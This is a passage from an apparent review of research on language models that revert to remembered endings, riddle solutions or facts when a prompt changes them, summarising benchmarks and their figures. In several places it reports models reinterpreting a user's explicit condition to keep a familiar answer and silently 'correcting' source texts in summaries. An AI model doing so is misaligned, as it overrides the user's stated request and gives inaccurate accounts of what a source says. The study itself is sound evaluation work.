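*Retell, Reward, Repeat* then compares two ways of training a model to rewrite endings. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate human rewrites. In reinforcement learning, which needs no human rewrites, the model writes 16 endings to the same story, an LLM judge scores them, and training makes the endings that score above the group's average more probable. Gemini graded only the final results, so training could not fit the models to its scoring.

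The table shows average overall scores out of 3 on the 1,871 stories in the test set. Human rewrites scored 2.81.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for this task | 2.08 | 1.94 | 2.22 |
| Imitating human rewrites | 2.26 | 2.32 | 2.21 |
| Reward for the three criteria | 2.40 | 2.02 | 2.33 |
| Reward for narrativity | 2.55 | 2.52 | 2.43 |

Imitation training made the endings about as complete as the human ones, but it lowered all three models' logic scores. Llama's fell from 2.74 to 2.32. The trained models often repeated the original ending, which is complete but no longer makes sense. In one story, Max and May play darts at a tavern and May wins. In the changed version, they don't play darts because they aren't competitive. The trained Llama wrote that Max played very well at cards, then added, "But May threw even better than him."

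Another experiment supports this explanation. Training Llama with ROUGE-L similarity as the reward lowered its overall score to 1.95, below where it had started, and its logic score to 2.01. Qin and colleagues had found that higher word overlap tends to go with less respect for the change, and this result shows that training a model for overlap can make its stories worse.

A fourth annotator compared the endings that two versions of Llama wrote for 50 stories, without knowing which version wrote which. The annotator preferred the version trained on narrativity 72% of the time and the version trained by imitation 28%. One reader's preference is weak evidence, but it agrees with Gemini's scores.

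### How Kimmy comes back to life

These averages can hide failures on individual stories. In one story, Kimmy's plane crashes and kills everyone on board, but after imitation training, Llama and Qwen still sent her sightseeing in Paris, as Olmo did. Llama also repeated the original ending word for word, and Qwen added only that Kimmy was excited "about the trip".

The models rewarded for narrativity did not copy, but two of the three wrote endings in which Kimmy survives. In Llama's version she clings to debris as "the only survivor", and rescuers bring her home, forever changed. In Qwen's version she survives "miraculously", mourns her classmates, and then travels to Paris alone. Only Olmo's version kept her death and ended in mourning. Gemini gave both survival stories the lowest score for logic and the highest for narrativity.

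This is drift rather than reversion, because the crash still happens and the classmates die, but the story then undoes Kimmy's death. In Qwen's version she even gets her trip. The reward may have encouraged this, since a story scores higher for narrativity if someone notices the disruption and tries to put it right, which Kimmy can't do if she is dead. Three endings to one story are too few to show whether it did, and a general preference for gentle endings would produce the same result.

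The paper's main text attributes a sound ending, in which the wreckage lies at the bottom of the ocean, to the Llama model trained on narrativity. But the appendix attributes that ending to the model trained on the three criteria, and the survival story to the model trained on narrativity.

The best training method in the study therefore still produced stories that contradicted the one fact they had to keep. A higher average score does little for a user who asks for a character to die if the character recovers in the next paragraph.

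### Following one change through a longer tale

Another way to check an ending is to ask a question about it. *Evaluation of Instruction-Following Ability for Large Language Models on Story-Ending Generation* (2024) uses a reading-comprehension model to decide whether an ending follows the user's instruction. In one example, Kate and Jan buy snacks, and Jan laughs so hard that soda comes out of her nose. The model is asked what would happen if both girls found the joke funny. The older model FLAN-T5 wrote that Jan would have to clean up the soda, which is plausible but doesn't address the joke, and the checker marked it as failing. The instruction does not contradict a known ending, so the example tests whether a model follows an instruction at all, which is easier than overriding an ending it has learned.

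In longer stories, a model can fail in a different way, by making a change early on and then writing an ending that doesn't reflect it. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025), which tests whether models can detect plot holes, includes a procedure for changing one fact in a three-act story. A model first lists the facts the story has established, such as that a princess hated a peasant farmer. It then proposes the opposite of each fact and estimates how much the story would change. Finally, it rewrites all three acts with one fact reversed, staying close to the original.

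The second step would be useful in a changed-ending test because some changes have hardly any consequences. If the princess wears a different dress, a model can leave almost everything else alone and still be right. But if she loves the farmer from the start, any scene in which he has to win her over needs a new purpose. Leaving such a scene unchanged creates a plot hole, an event that conflicts with what the story has already established.

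### Current models and causes

The most recent study, *CoBe* by Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues, tested GPT-5.4-Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the flagship models of April 2026. Each of its 2,377 items describes a situation in about 38 words and asks the model to rewrite it as if one thing had been different. Each item also has a list of what must change and what must stay the same. The rewrite must use words such as "because" and "despite" correctly and, for some items, make a quantity rise or fall as it should. A rewrite passes only if it meets every criterion.

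GPT passed 55.7% of the time, Gemini 53.7% and Claude 52.4%, an average of 53.94%. Gemma, a much smaller open model with 27 billion parameters, reached 48.5%. The three ways of phrasing the request gave almost the same results, so awkward wording does not explain the failures.

The models changed details they should have kept more often than they missed changes they should have made. In one item, a surgeon sees a fractured thigh bone on a scan and schedules an operation. The prompt asks for a rewrite in which he recommends physiotherapy instead. Claude removed the fracture, which made physiotherapy a sensible choice. In the expected answer, the bone is still broken and the medical staff are baffled.

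Raghavan and colleagues count such answers as wrong because they use computer scientist Judea Pearl's definition of counterfactuals. The writer keeps everything that led up to the event, changes the event itself as if by a miracle, and then works out the consequences. In their example, if Oswald had not shot John F. Kennedy, and nobody else was going to, Kennedy would have lived. Learning that Oswald did not in fact shoot him calls for a different kind of reasoning, which looks for another explanation of the known outcome. Because Kennedy is dead, the right conclusion is that somebody else shot him.

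The definition works well when a user changes an early event. If the friar's letter reaches Romeo, the feud and the secret marriage should stay as they were. But the definition fits storytelling badly when an item changes the final outcome. In one such item, a high carbon content makes steel brittle and the alloy fractures. When asked for an alloy that had not fractured, Claude reduced the carbon. The expected answer keeps the brittle steel and says that the alloy held "despite this". By the same rule, if the lovers in *Romeo and Juliet* live, Romeo would still have to drink the poison and survive it. Most readers would rather have the letter arrive on time, and a user who says only that the lovers live hasn't specified how.

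The pass rate may also be too low because of the grading. Claude Opus 4.7 served as the judge, although it was also one of the models under test and came last of the three. Raghavan and colleagues had three people grade 100 rewrites by one of the models, and the reported error rates imply the following counts:

| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Most people accepted | 46 | 21 |
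| Most people rejected | 2 | 31 |

People accepted 67 of the 100 rewrites and the judge accepted 48. If the judge was equally strict with the three flagship models, people would have accepted about 76% of their rewrites, compared with the judge's 54%. This is only a rough estimate, because the sample comes from a single model. Raghavan and colleagues think the judge was sometimes right when it disagreed with people, for example where an item required knowledge of chemistry that the human graders may have lacked. All three graders agreed on only 65 of the 100 rewrites.

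Even at 76%, about one in four rewrites of these two- or three-sentence texts would be wrong. Some of those errors are hard to dismiss as matters of taste. In one item, a professor has noticed that the sky stays clear whenever he listens to classical music on the way to his observatory. One night he drives in silence, and clouds hide a comet. Asked to have him listen to music that night, Gemini gave him a clear sky, even though music doesn't affect the weather.

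A difference between the two tests, rather than between older and newer models, could explain why the older models changed too little on TimeTravel and the newer ones changed too much on CoBe. TimeTravel changes the second of five sentences, so there is only one earlier sentence that a model could wrongly alter. CoBe often changes something with several causes before it, which gives a model far more opportunity to wrongly alter earlier events.

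### From five sentences to five acts

All of these tests give the model the text that it has to change, so a model that repeats the old ending may be copying from the prompt rather than recalling the story. A user who asks for a new ending to *Romeo and Juliet* usually doesn't paste in the play, so any return to the old ending has to come from training. A model could avoid one of these errors and still make the other. Oram's trial allowed both, since the pasted summary included the drowning.

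Fame could also make the task easier. A model has little information about Kimmy beyond five sentences, but its training data probably contains a great deal about why Romeo dies. It can use details such as the quarantine that delays the letter and the timing of the sleeping drug to construct a believable way to save him. A test on obscure stories measures neither this advantage nor the stronger tendency to reproduce a famous ending, and the two effects could partly cancel out.

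Models probably drift more in longer endings. A TimeTravel ending has about 50 tokens, while the last act of a play has thousands, and each familiar scene is another chance to drift. Yet two of the three models trained on narrativity undid Kimmy's death in endings of three or four short sentences, so drift can happen even in a short ending, at least with a small model whose training rewards recovery from disaster.

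TimeTravel has also been public since 2019, so newer models may have seen its stories and human rewrites in training and could score well partly from memory. Raghavan and colleagues' items are newer, so the models they tested are less likely to have seen them. However, those items measure a strict kind of causal editing that many storytellers would not want to follow.

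## What happens when a famous riddle is altered?

An altered riddle is the cleanest short version of the changed-ending test. The tester changes one condition of a famous riddle so that the right answer changes too, and nobody has to judge whether a plot holds together. The prompt doesn't include the riddle's original solution, so a model that gives the familiar answer can't have copied it from the prompt, as it could with the five-sentence stories.

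A tester who alters a riddle usually doesn't mention the change, unlike a user who asks for a new ending to a story. The model therefore has to detect the change as well as act on it.

### Riddles with the trick removed

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solution is that his horse is called Sunday. *The Riddle Riddle*, published in June 2026, includes a version in which he rides out on Monday, the day after he arrived, so no trick is needed to explain it. The experimenters collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick, keeping the format and approximate length.

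Nine models each answered all 60 questions ten times. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, and none of the models used an extended reasoning mode. An LLM judge graded the answers and accepted any that resolved the question logically, even if it was not the expected one. A person independently graded 240 of the responses and agreed closely with the judge.

The models answered 84.9% of the genuine riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. In about nine out of ten errors on the altered riddles, the model answered as if there were a trick. For example, in one genuine riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, which is possible because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish, so there must be four people, and the old solution is wrong because it has only three.

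A hundred adults at Princeton University showed the opposite pattern. Each answered three genuine riddles and three altered ones. They got 50.5% of the genuine riddles right and 80.5% of the altered ones, so the altered questions were fairly easy for people.

### Knowing the riddle by heart

The experimenters also tested how well the models had memorized the original riddles. They gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The table shows how many of the 30 riddles each model completed almost exactly, along with its accuracy on both kinds of question.

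| Model | Riddles recited almost exactly | Genuine riddles correct | Altered riddles correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
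| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

Models that recited more riddles also solved more of the genuine ones. For individual riddles, an increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of solving the genuine version by 1.43 and the odds of solving the altered version by 0.76. The second effect would lower a model's chance of solving an altered riddle from 50% to about 43%. Memory hurt performance in a similar way in the memo trap.

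Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recited the same share of riddles, yet Gemini solved more than twice as many of the altered ones. It looked for a trick in only about 3% of its answers to those, compared with 78% for Claude. A strong memory of a text therefore need not prevent a model from accepting a change to it, although the experiment doesn't show why the two models differed.

### Puzzles made trivial

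In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) named their test after the tendency to reproduce a remembered solution that no longer fits. They started with 25 base puzzles, most of them classics, and wrote 149 variants by hand, altering a number or a constraint so that the answer changed. Many variants are trivial to solve. In one, a man has to measure out 4 litres with a set of jugs, but one jug already contains exactly 4 litres, so he doesn't need to pour anything.

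They also rewrote 43 of the more open-ended variants to narrow the possible answers. In one puzzle, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge or getting its fur wet. The rewritten question asks which is more likely, that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. The frozen river is a familiar solution, but the hot day makes it implausible.

The leading models solved nearly all the base puzzles but far fewer of the variants. OpenAI's o3 solved 60% of the variants, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58%, Claude Sonnet 4 54% and GPT-4o 30%. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found 48 variants that o3 solved and GPT-4o missed, and 3 with the reverse result. They present this as a benefit of reasoning before answering, but the two models also differ in other ways.

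In the original version of one puzzle, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle and each picks a direction at random. They avoid a collision only if all three go the same way, which happens in two of eight cases, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they can't collide. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4, doing the arithmetic correctly but assuming that each ant could still go either way.

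To classify such errors, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues divided each step of a model's reasoning into a premise and a conclusion and judged them separately. A step can draw a bad conclusion from a good premise, draw a bad one from a bad premise, or reach a correct conclusion by luck. They then sorted the faulty premises into five types:

- *Evidence misrepresentation*: the premise distorts what the puzzle says, as in the ants example.
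- *Insufficient evidence*: the premise is true but doesn't support the conclusion.
- *Unsupported assumption*: the model adds something that the puzzle doesn't say.
- *Cascading error*: the model builds on an earlier wrong conclusion.
- *Faulty postulate*: the model states an assumption that it has derived incorrectly.

About half of the reasoning steps from five open models were sound. The most common fault in the premises was insufficient evidence, at 24% to 27%, followed by unsupported assumptions, at 21% to 23%. The categories don't show whether a model was recalling an old solution, so these figures don't show how many errors were phantom recall. They are also approximate, because GPT-4o did the sorting and matched human annotators only 71% of the time.

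As a remedy, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues prompted models to read the puzzle twice, solve it step by step and check the answer against the question, and not to use memorised solutions or "standard" interpretations that the puzzle doesn't state. Accuracy on the variants rose by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points in the five open models. The best of them, Qwen, still reached only 56.4%, up from 49.7%.

### How "permanently" became "temporarily"

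A model that gives the old answer may have missed the change, or it may have detected it and produced a reason to disregard it. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these cases in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, and their clearest example is a puzzle about rabbits.

In the original riddle, which the medieval mathematician Fibonacci made famous, a newborn pair of rabbits takes a month to mature and then produces another pair every month. Each month's total is the sum of the previous two, so the number of pairs goes 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, and reaches 144 in the twelfth month. In the altered version the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never grows.

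A model that answered without extended reasoning got the altered riddle right. A reasoning model rejected the literal meaning as trivial and concluded that the rabbits must be "temporarily infertile". Adding "temporarily" restores the original puzzle, in which newborn rabbits need a month to mature, so the model could apply Fibonacci's sequence as usual.

Jang and colleagues built a set of 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 altered puzzles to measure how often this happens. They had GPT-4o-mini read the first 15 paragraphs of each response and decide whether any of it resembled the correct solution. If so, they counted the model as having understood the altered conditions. Qwen3-32B can answer with or without extended reasoning, which makes it a convenient test case. Its reported scores on the puzzles imply roughly the following results for every 100 answers:

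| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Understood the conditions, right answer | 63 | 37 |
| Understood the conditions, wrong answer | 22 | 59 |
| Missed the conditions, right answer | 5 | 0 |
| Missed the conditions, wrong answer | 11 | 3 |

With reasoning, the model missed the conditions less often but gave far more wrong answers, nearly all of which began like the correct solution. Making the change more noticeable would do little to help a model like this.

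The measure favours short answers because fifteen paragraphs may cover an entire brief response, so a correct one would almost automatically count as showing that the model understood the conditions. But overall accuracy, which doesn't depend on this measure, also fell, from 68% to 37%. Among other models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on the puzzles fell from 73% to 53% when it reasoned, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 66% with or without reasoning.

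Jang and colleagues also compared each paragraph of reasoning with the solutions to the original and altered problems. In responses that ended in a wrong answer, later paragraphs were more likely to resemble the original solution, which suggests that the reasoning drifted toward it.

Cutting the reasoning short was a poor remedy because it hurt accuracy on the original problems more than it helped on the altered ones. When Qwen3-32B was stopped after 2,000 tokens, its accuracy on altered problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 30% to 51%, but its accuracy on the original problems fell from 73% to 29%.

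A story generator could explain away a changed ending in much the same way. If it is told that Romeo and Juliet live, it might write that they die in the tomb but live on in the memory of Verona. The story would include the instruction but reinterpret it so that Shakespeare's ending stayed the same.

### Have newer models outgrown the problem?

The newest evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of questions that are easy for people. It has 136 groups of four closely related questions, some about images, and 18 models answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row. The five models averaged 86% on this measure.

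| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |

Some drop is inevitable, because one mistake in 16 fails the whole group. If a model were right 97% of the time and made errors at random, it would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61). The five best models did much better than that because their errors clustered on particular questions. A model can therefore answer one altered riddle correctly almost every time and repeatedly fail another that looks just like it.

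About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images and had nothing to do with familiar texts. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition had changed. These errors made up less than 1% of all the answers in the study. Most of the questions had no familiar version, so that figure doesn't measure how often the model fails on altered riddles.

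Newer models have clearly improved on these questions. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played no part in choosing them, got all 16 answers right 54% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-6.2 Sol. More reasoning also generally helped with text, unlike in Jang and colleagues' experiments. On questions about reasoning and language, Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 answers right 63% of the time at low effort and 84% at high effort. Jang and colleagues deliberately made many of their puzzles trivial, which leaves little for long reasoning to improve, so the different results may be due as much to the tests as to the models.

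The strongest models of late 2026 thus seem to make this mistake much less often than those of 2025, but they still make it. A more precise answer would require testing the newest models on the altered riddles themselves with reasoning switched on, and nobody seems to have published such a test. Claude Opus 4.6 solved only about a third of the riddles, but it was tested with reasoning switched off.

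### Perhaps it was a typing error

All of these results could be read more charitably, because people make typing errors and a helpful assistant often answers the question they meant to ask. "Randomly pick the clockwise direction" does look like a slip, and one model's answer included a note that it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". The question of how a cowboy could arrive on Sunday, stay one night and leave on Monday is also odd enough that a reader might well suspect a copying error. People also answer the question they assume was meant. When Kelly and colleagues asked four people about a treaty-related event that never happened, three named a real treaty.

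If this were the whole explanation, telling the model that the text contained no errors would prevent the mistakes. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, tried this with 158 pairs of short problems in Chinese. In one pair, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other, and the question is when they will meet. In the altered version, they drive in opposite directions, so they never meet. On average, the models scored 52 percentage points lower on the altered problems than on the originals.

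Yan and colleagues then added a statement that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and that the model should follow their literal meaning. The average gap shrank only to 47 points. OpenAI's o1 improved from 30% to 41% on the altered problems, and DeepSeek R1 from 23% to 26%. But the statement also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 82% to 44%, and Yan and colleagues noticed that models often became too strict about wording. When asked whether a game was fair, for instance, the models questioned the definition of "fair" and wouldn't give a definite answer.

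The statement worked better when the prompt also contained the original problem and its solution. Together, these additions raised the scores of nine leading models on the altered problems by an average of 12.5 points, and o1 reached 49%. A model given both versions can detect the changed wording and more easily treat it as intentional.

Jang and colleagues found a similar result with Qwen3-32B. They tried three hints telling the model that the problem contained no typos and that it should follow the instructions as given. Its accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 30% to between 36% and 43%, still well below the 73% it scored on the originals.

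Suspected typing errors therefore explain some of these early-2025 models' failures, but probably not most. A model could still doubt the assurance that there were no errors, since the person giving it could have missed one.

A model has much less reason to treat a requested change of ending as a typing error. The statements in these experiments confirmed that the text was correct without identifying what had changed, whereas "Romeo and Juliet now live" identifies the change and makes clear that the user wants it. Reversion should therefore be less common than the riddle results suggest, but even a direct statement can fail. One of Jang and colleagues' puzzles resembled the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs. The prompt said that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, but a reasoning model decided that this sentence was a typing error.

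## Do models follow a document that contradicts what they remember?

A model has to notice the change in an altered riddle, but a document can state a change outright. If an encyclopedia article in the prompt dates the first Moon landing to 1971 and someone asks the model for the year, the prompt supports 1971 while the model's parametric memory supports 1969. Researchers call this a *context–memory conflict*. It resembles a request for a new ending more closely than a riddle does, because the prompt states the new fact.

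Following a document differs from following a requested ending in two ways. An article about the Moon landing can be wrong, so a model that answers from memory instead may spare the user an error. That reason doesn't apply to a requested ending, which can't be factually wrong. Experiments with documents also usually ask for a single name, date or number, so the model doesn't have to stay consistent with its answer for a whole act, as it might when rewriting an ending.

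### Separating memory from difficulty

If a model does worse on an invented document than on a real one, the invented document may just be harder. Earlier comparisons often couldn't rule this out. The CofCA benchmark, for example, used different passages and questions for its real and invented material, so a difference in difficulty could explain the whole gap. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) instead compared each document with altered copies of itself.

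The researchers started with 100 texts, mostly Wikipedia introductions to famous subjects such as the Apollo program, and prepared 12 questions about each. They then made ten altered copies of every text by replacing the names, numbers and dates with invented ones. Rules kept the copies coherent. For example, if a text reports 14 casualties, 9 of them injured and 5 dead, the new numbers must also add up. An AI agent drafted the questions and rules, and 15 people spent about 200 hours checking them. Almost half of the questions and answers needed human correction.

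The sentences and the reasoning steps stay the same in every copy, so a difference in accuracy should come from how familiar the content is. The prompt told models to use only the document. All nine models did worse on the altered texts, including these six:

| Model | Original documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.7% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.8% | 88.8% |
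| Gemma 4 26B | 87.3% | 85.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.9% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 76.9% |

Claude made 1.78 times as many errors, although its drop in score looks small. The overall scores also include questions whose answers stay the same and questions that the document doesn't answer. On reasoning questions whose answers change, every model lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points. The paper's abstract mentions drops of up to 15.7%, but that figure comes from one small model on one type of question.

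These drops show that models reason better about familiar things, but not that they stick to remembered facts when a document contradicts them. A fully altered document describes invented people in invented places, so the model has no memory that conflicts with it. Tighidet and colleagues also softened phrases such as "the greatest sprinter" so that models would not connect an invented name with a real person. The main comparison is therefore closer to replacing a story's characters than to changing its ending.

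### Familiar names with new facts

Two further experiments created a real conflict. In one, Tighidet and colleagues varied the share of names, numbers and dates they replaced in each document. Claude's accuracy fell to 91.9% when they replaced 80% of these details, then rose to 92.3% when they replaced them all. Five of the other six models showed a similar recovery, none by more than 0.9 points. A mixture of true and false details may be slightly harder for models than entirely false ones, but differences this small could be due to chance.

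The other experiment kept the familiar names and changed only the numbers and dates. It measured how often a model's wrong answer was the original, true one, which is equivalent to reversion. This "shortcut rate" was between 2.0% and 3.2% for the four models tested.

The rate is easy to misread because it averages over all questions and counts those the model never got wrong as zero, which lowers the figure for accurate models. Claude answered each of the 300 reasoning questions for several altered copies and gave 307 wrong answers in total, and its rate was 2.8%. If all the errors came from 100 of those questions, the rate on those 100 would be about 8.5%.

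The same averaging also limits how often the models could have reverted to the original answer. For any question, that answer's share of all answers can't exceed its share of the wrong ones, so at most 2.8% of all Claude's answers can have reverted. When plainly told to rely on the document, these models seldom returned to the fact they remembered.

### Corrections that nobody asked for

Summarizing a document is closer to storytelling than answering a question about one fact, because the model chooses what to mention and how. In *Harmful Factuality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied summaries in which a model corrects its source without saying so, an error they call *harmful factuality hallucination*. Their example is a student's essay that describes Confucius as a US philosopher of the Civil War period. A summary that calls him Chinese is right about Confucius but misrepresents the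 essay, and a teacher who relied on it would not learn of the student's mistake.

One study replaced names in 1,000 Wikipedia texts using two methods. The "soft" method adds random noise to the numbers that represent a name inside a language model, then picks the nearest single token. The "hard" method has GPT-4o choose a plausible substitute of the same type, such as Isaac Newton for Albert Einstein. Eight models summarised and rephrased the edited texts. A program counted an output as a harmful correction if it contained the original name but not the false one.

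In its summaries, GPT-4o changed 5.4% of the softly altered names back to the originals. This figure understates how readily it corrects names, because a summary leaves most of them out. The table therefore also gives corrections as a share of the altered names that the summary mentioned in either their original or altered form, calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Soft: all names | Soft: names mentioned | Hard: all names | Hard: names mentioned |
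|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.9% | 6% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.8% | 20% | 1.9% | 6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.8% | 19% | 1.5% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 32% | 2.1% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.9% | 33% | 2.5% | 12% |
| o4-mini | 7.7% | 41% | 3.5% | 14% |

Larger models generally made more corrections than smaller ones from the same developer. Li and colleagues describe reasoning models as more robust, but the reasoning model o4-mini had the highest correction rate in summaries.

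The hard method better shows how a model handles a deliberate change of plot, because the soft method can turn a long name into a single odd word. It is more reasonable for a model to correct text that looks garbled.

Even the hard figures may be too high. The paper doesn't make clear whether its authors altered every mention of a name or only the first. If the original name remained later in the text, a summary could use it and still be faithful. When they excluded names that occur more than once, GPT-4o's corrections in the first quarter of each text fell from 11% to 7% of the names mentioned, so repeated names seem to explain only part of the effect.

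Li and colleagues propose three mechanisms:

- *Error correction*: the model openly disputes the text. Given a text that calls Kilimanjaro the highest mountain in the world, it writes "Mount Everest, not Kilimanjaro".
- *Coreference and homonym mixing*: the model loses track of which names refer to the same thing, for example by treating IBM and International Business Machines as two companies.
- *Conflation*: the model merges separate facts. If a text mentions a film with Leonardo DiCaprio and an award for Brad Pitt, the summary puts both actors in the film.

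The evidence for these mechanisms comes from outputs that contained both the original and the false name. A silent correction contains only the original name, so it may have a different cause. A new version of *Romeo and Juliet* that ended with a note saying the lovers really die would be a clear case of error correction.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 made about half as many corrections in softly altered texts when the prompt included two extra sentences telling them to use only the given text and not their "interior knowledge".

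### Why the published figures range from half to nearly all

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tries to reconcile two seemingly contradictory results. In a 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues, models kept to their remembered answer about 47% of the time. In a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues, they followed the document about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata reports a gap of 49 points, but this figure compares two different behaviors, keeping to memory and following the document. Models in the older study followed the document at most 53% of the time, so the gap is at least 43 points.

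The quality of the documents may explain the gap. Longpre and colleagues swapped a name in an existing passage, which can leave details that still fit the original. For example, an article edited to make London the capital of Poland might still place it on the Vistula. Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the false answer. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to this difference but didn't test that explanation.

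Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, ran a similar comparison on 31 open models. They gave each model a false statement, for example that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. Every model followed the prompt more often when a coherent passage of about 120 tokens replaced the bare statement. The increase ranged from 1 to 57 percentage points, with a median of 19, less than half the gap between the two older studies.

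Even those 19 points may not come from coherence alone, since a passage that elaborates on a claim is likely to repeat it. In Pythia, an older family of small models, stating the false capital twice instead of once made the models follow it 85% to 97% of the time. Extra length is a less likely explanation. An unrelated paragraph about plant cells raised one Pythia model's rate from 29% to 93% but lowered the rate of some newer models by as much as 39 points.

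Recent models often follow a false claim even without a coherent passage to support it. Jeripity Venkata placed a single unsupported false sentence before each of 450 questions, many of them about films and books. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each followed it at least 97% of the time. The models often didn't know the correct answer, since the five in the study could answer only 40% to 62% of the questions unaided. But Claude and GPT-5.5 also followed the false sentence 98.7% of the time on the best-known subjects. Part of the gap between the 2021 and 2024 studies may therefore come from differences in the models rather than the documents.

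### When the model has already answered

Models were less likely to follow the false sentence after they had already answered the question. Jeripity Venkata asked each question, left the model's reply in the conversation, and then presented the false sentence as a new source that contradicted that reply. The table shows how often the models followed the false sentence, with subjects sorted into thirds by Wikipedia page views.

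| Model | Sentence alone, best-known subjects | After answering, least-known subjects | After answering, best-known subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 95% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 95% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72% | 85% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94% | 64% | 43% |

For Claude and GPT-5.5, fame made almost no difference when the false sentence came alone, but it made a large difference when the models had answered first. The odds formula from the first section fits both results if answering first weakens the false sentence's influence enough for the strength of the prior to matter.

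If a user first asks how *Romeo and Juliet* ends and then requests a different ending, the model might therefore revert to the original ending more often than if the user requests the change straight away. This is only a guess, because a user who wants a new story isn't disputing the model's answer. A tester could easily check it by running the same request both ways.

### When the task decides which source to use

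In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) argue that earlier findings conflict partly because researchers mostly studied one task, answering questions about a passage. For their own tests, they established what each of six models consistently believed, then prepared three passages for each belief, one that agreed with it, one that contradicted it plausibly and one that contradicted it absurdly. If a model believed that a boulder had carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible contradiction attributed them to Mars's gravity and the absurd one to a dance party.

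Contradictions had little effect when the models only had to copy a sentence. When they had to answer purely from the passage, all six did worse if it contradicted what they remembered, and GPT-5.2 lost about 31 points on the absurd passages. GPT-5.2 also tended to follow the passage when the task was to ignore it and answer from memory. Plausible contradictions reduced its accuracy on that task from 89.2% to 33.7%, while absurd ones reduced it only to 71.8%.

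Jeripity Venkata also varied the instruction. When the prompt told the models to rely only on the document, all five followed the false sentence essentially every time. When it told them to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed it 6% of the time, Claude 8%, Gemini 12%, Llama 51% and DeepSeek 71%.

Both studies support the idea that the task matters, but they disagree about whether telling a model to use the document is enough, probably because their materials differed. Jeripity Venkata's document was one sentence that contained the answer, so a model could copy it, and Sun and colleagues also found that copying was easy. Sun and colleagues' other tasks required a model to read a longer passage, write an explanation and choose among four options. A changed ending requires far more than copying, so a tester shouldn't expect 100% compliance. The 31-point loss is probably too pessimistic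 an estimate, though, because the lovers' survival is much more believable than a dance party on Phobos.

Wording matters too, even when the false statement and the task stay the same. Fouilhé and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital when the prompt ended with an ordinary question, but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name. They gave the models raw text to complete instead of a chat message, so a chatbot may be less sensitive to wording. Still, a test that uses only one wording could make a model look as if it always follows the document or almost never does.

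The same conflict can affect an LLM judge. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a passage recommends treating toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. A model repeated this advice, which matched the expected answer that home treatment is possible, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, marked the response wrong because the advice was dangerous. A judge that knows Shakespeare's ending could similarly mark a rewrite wrong even if it faithfully follows the changed ending.

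### Accepting one change and keeping the rest

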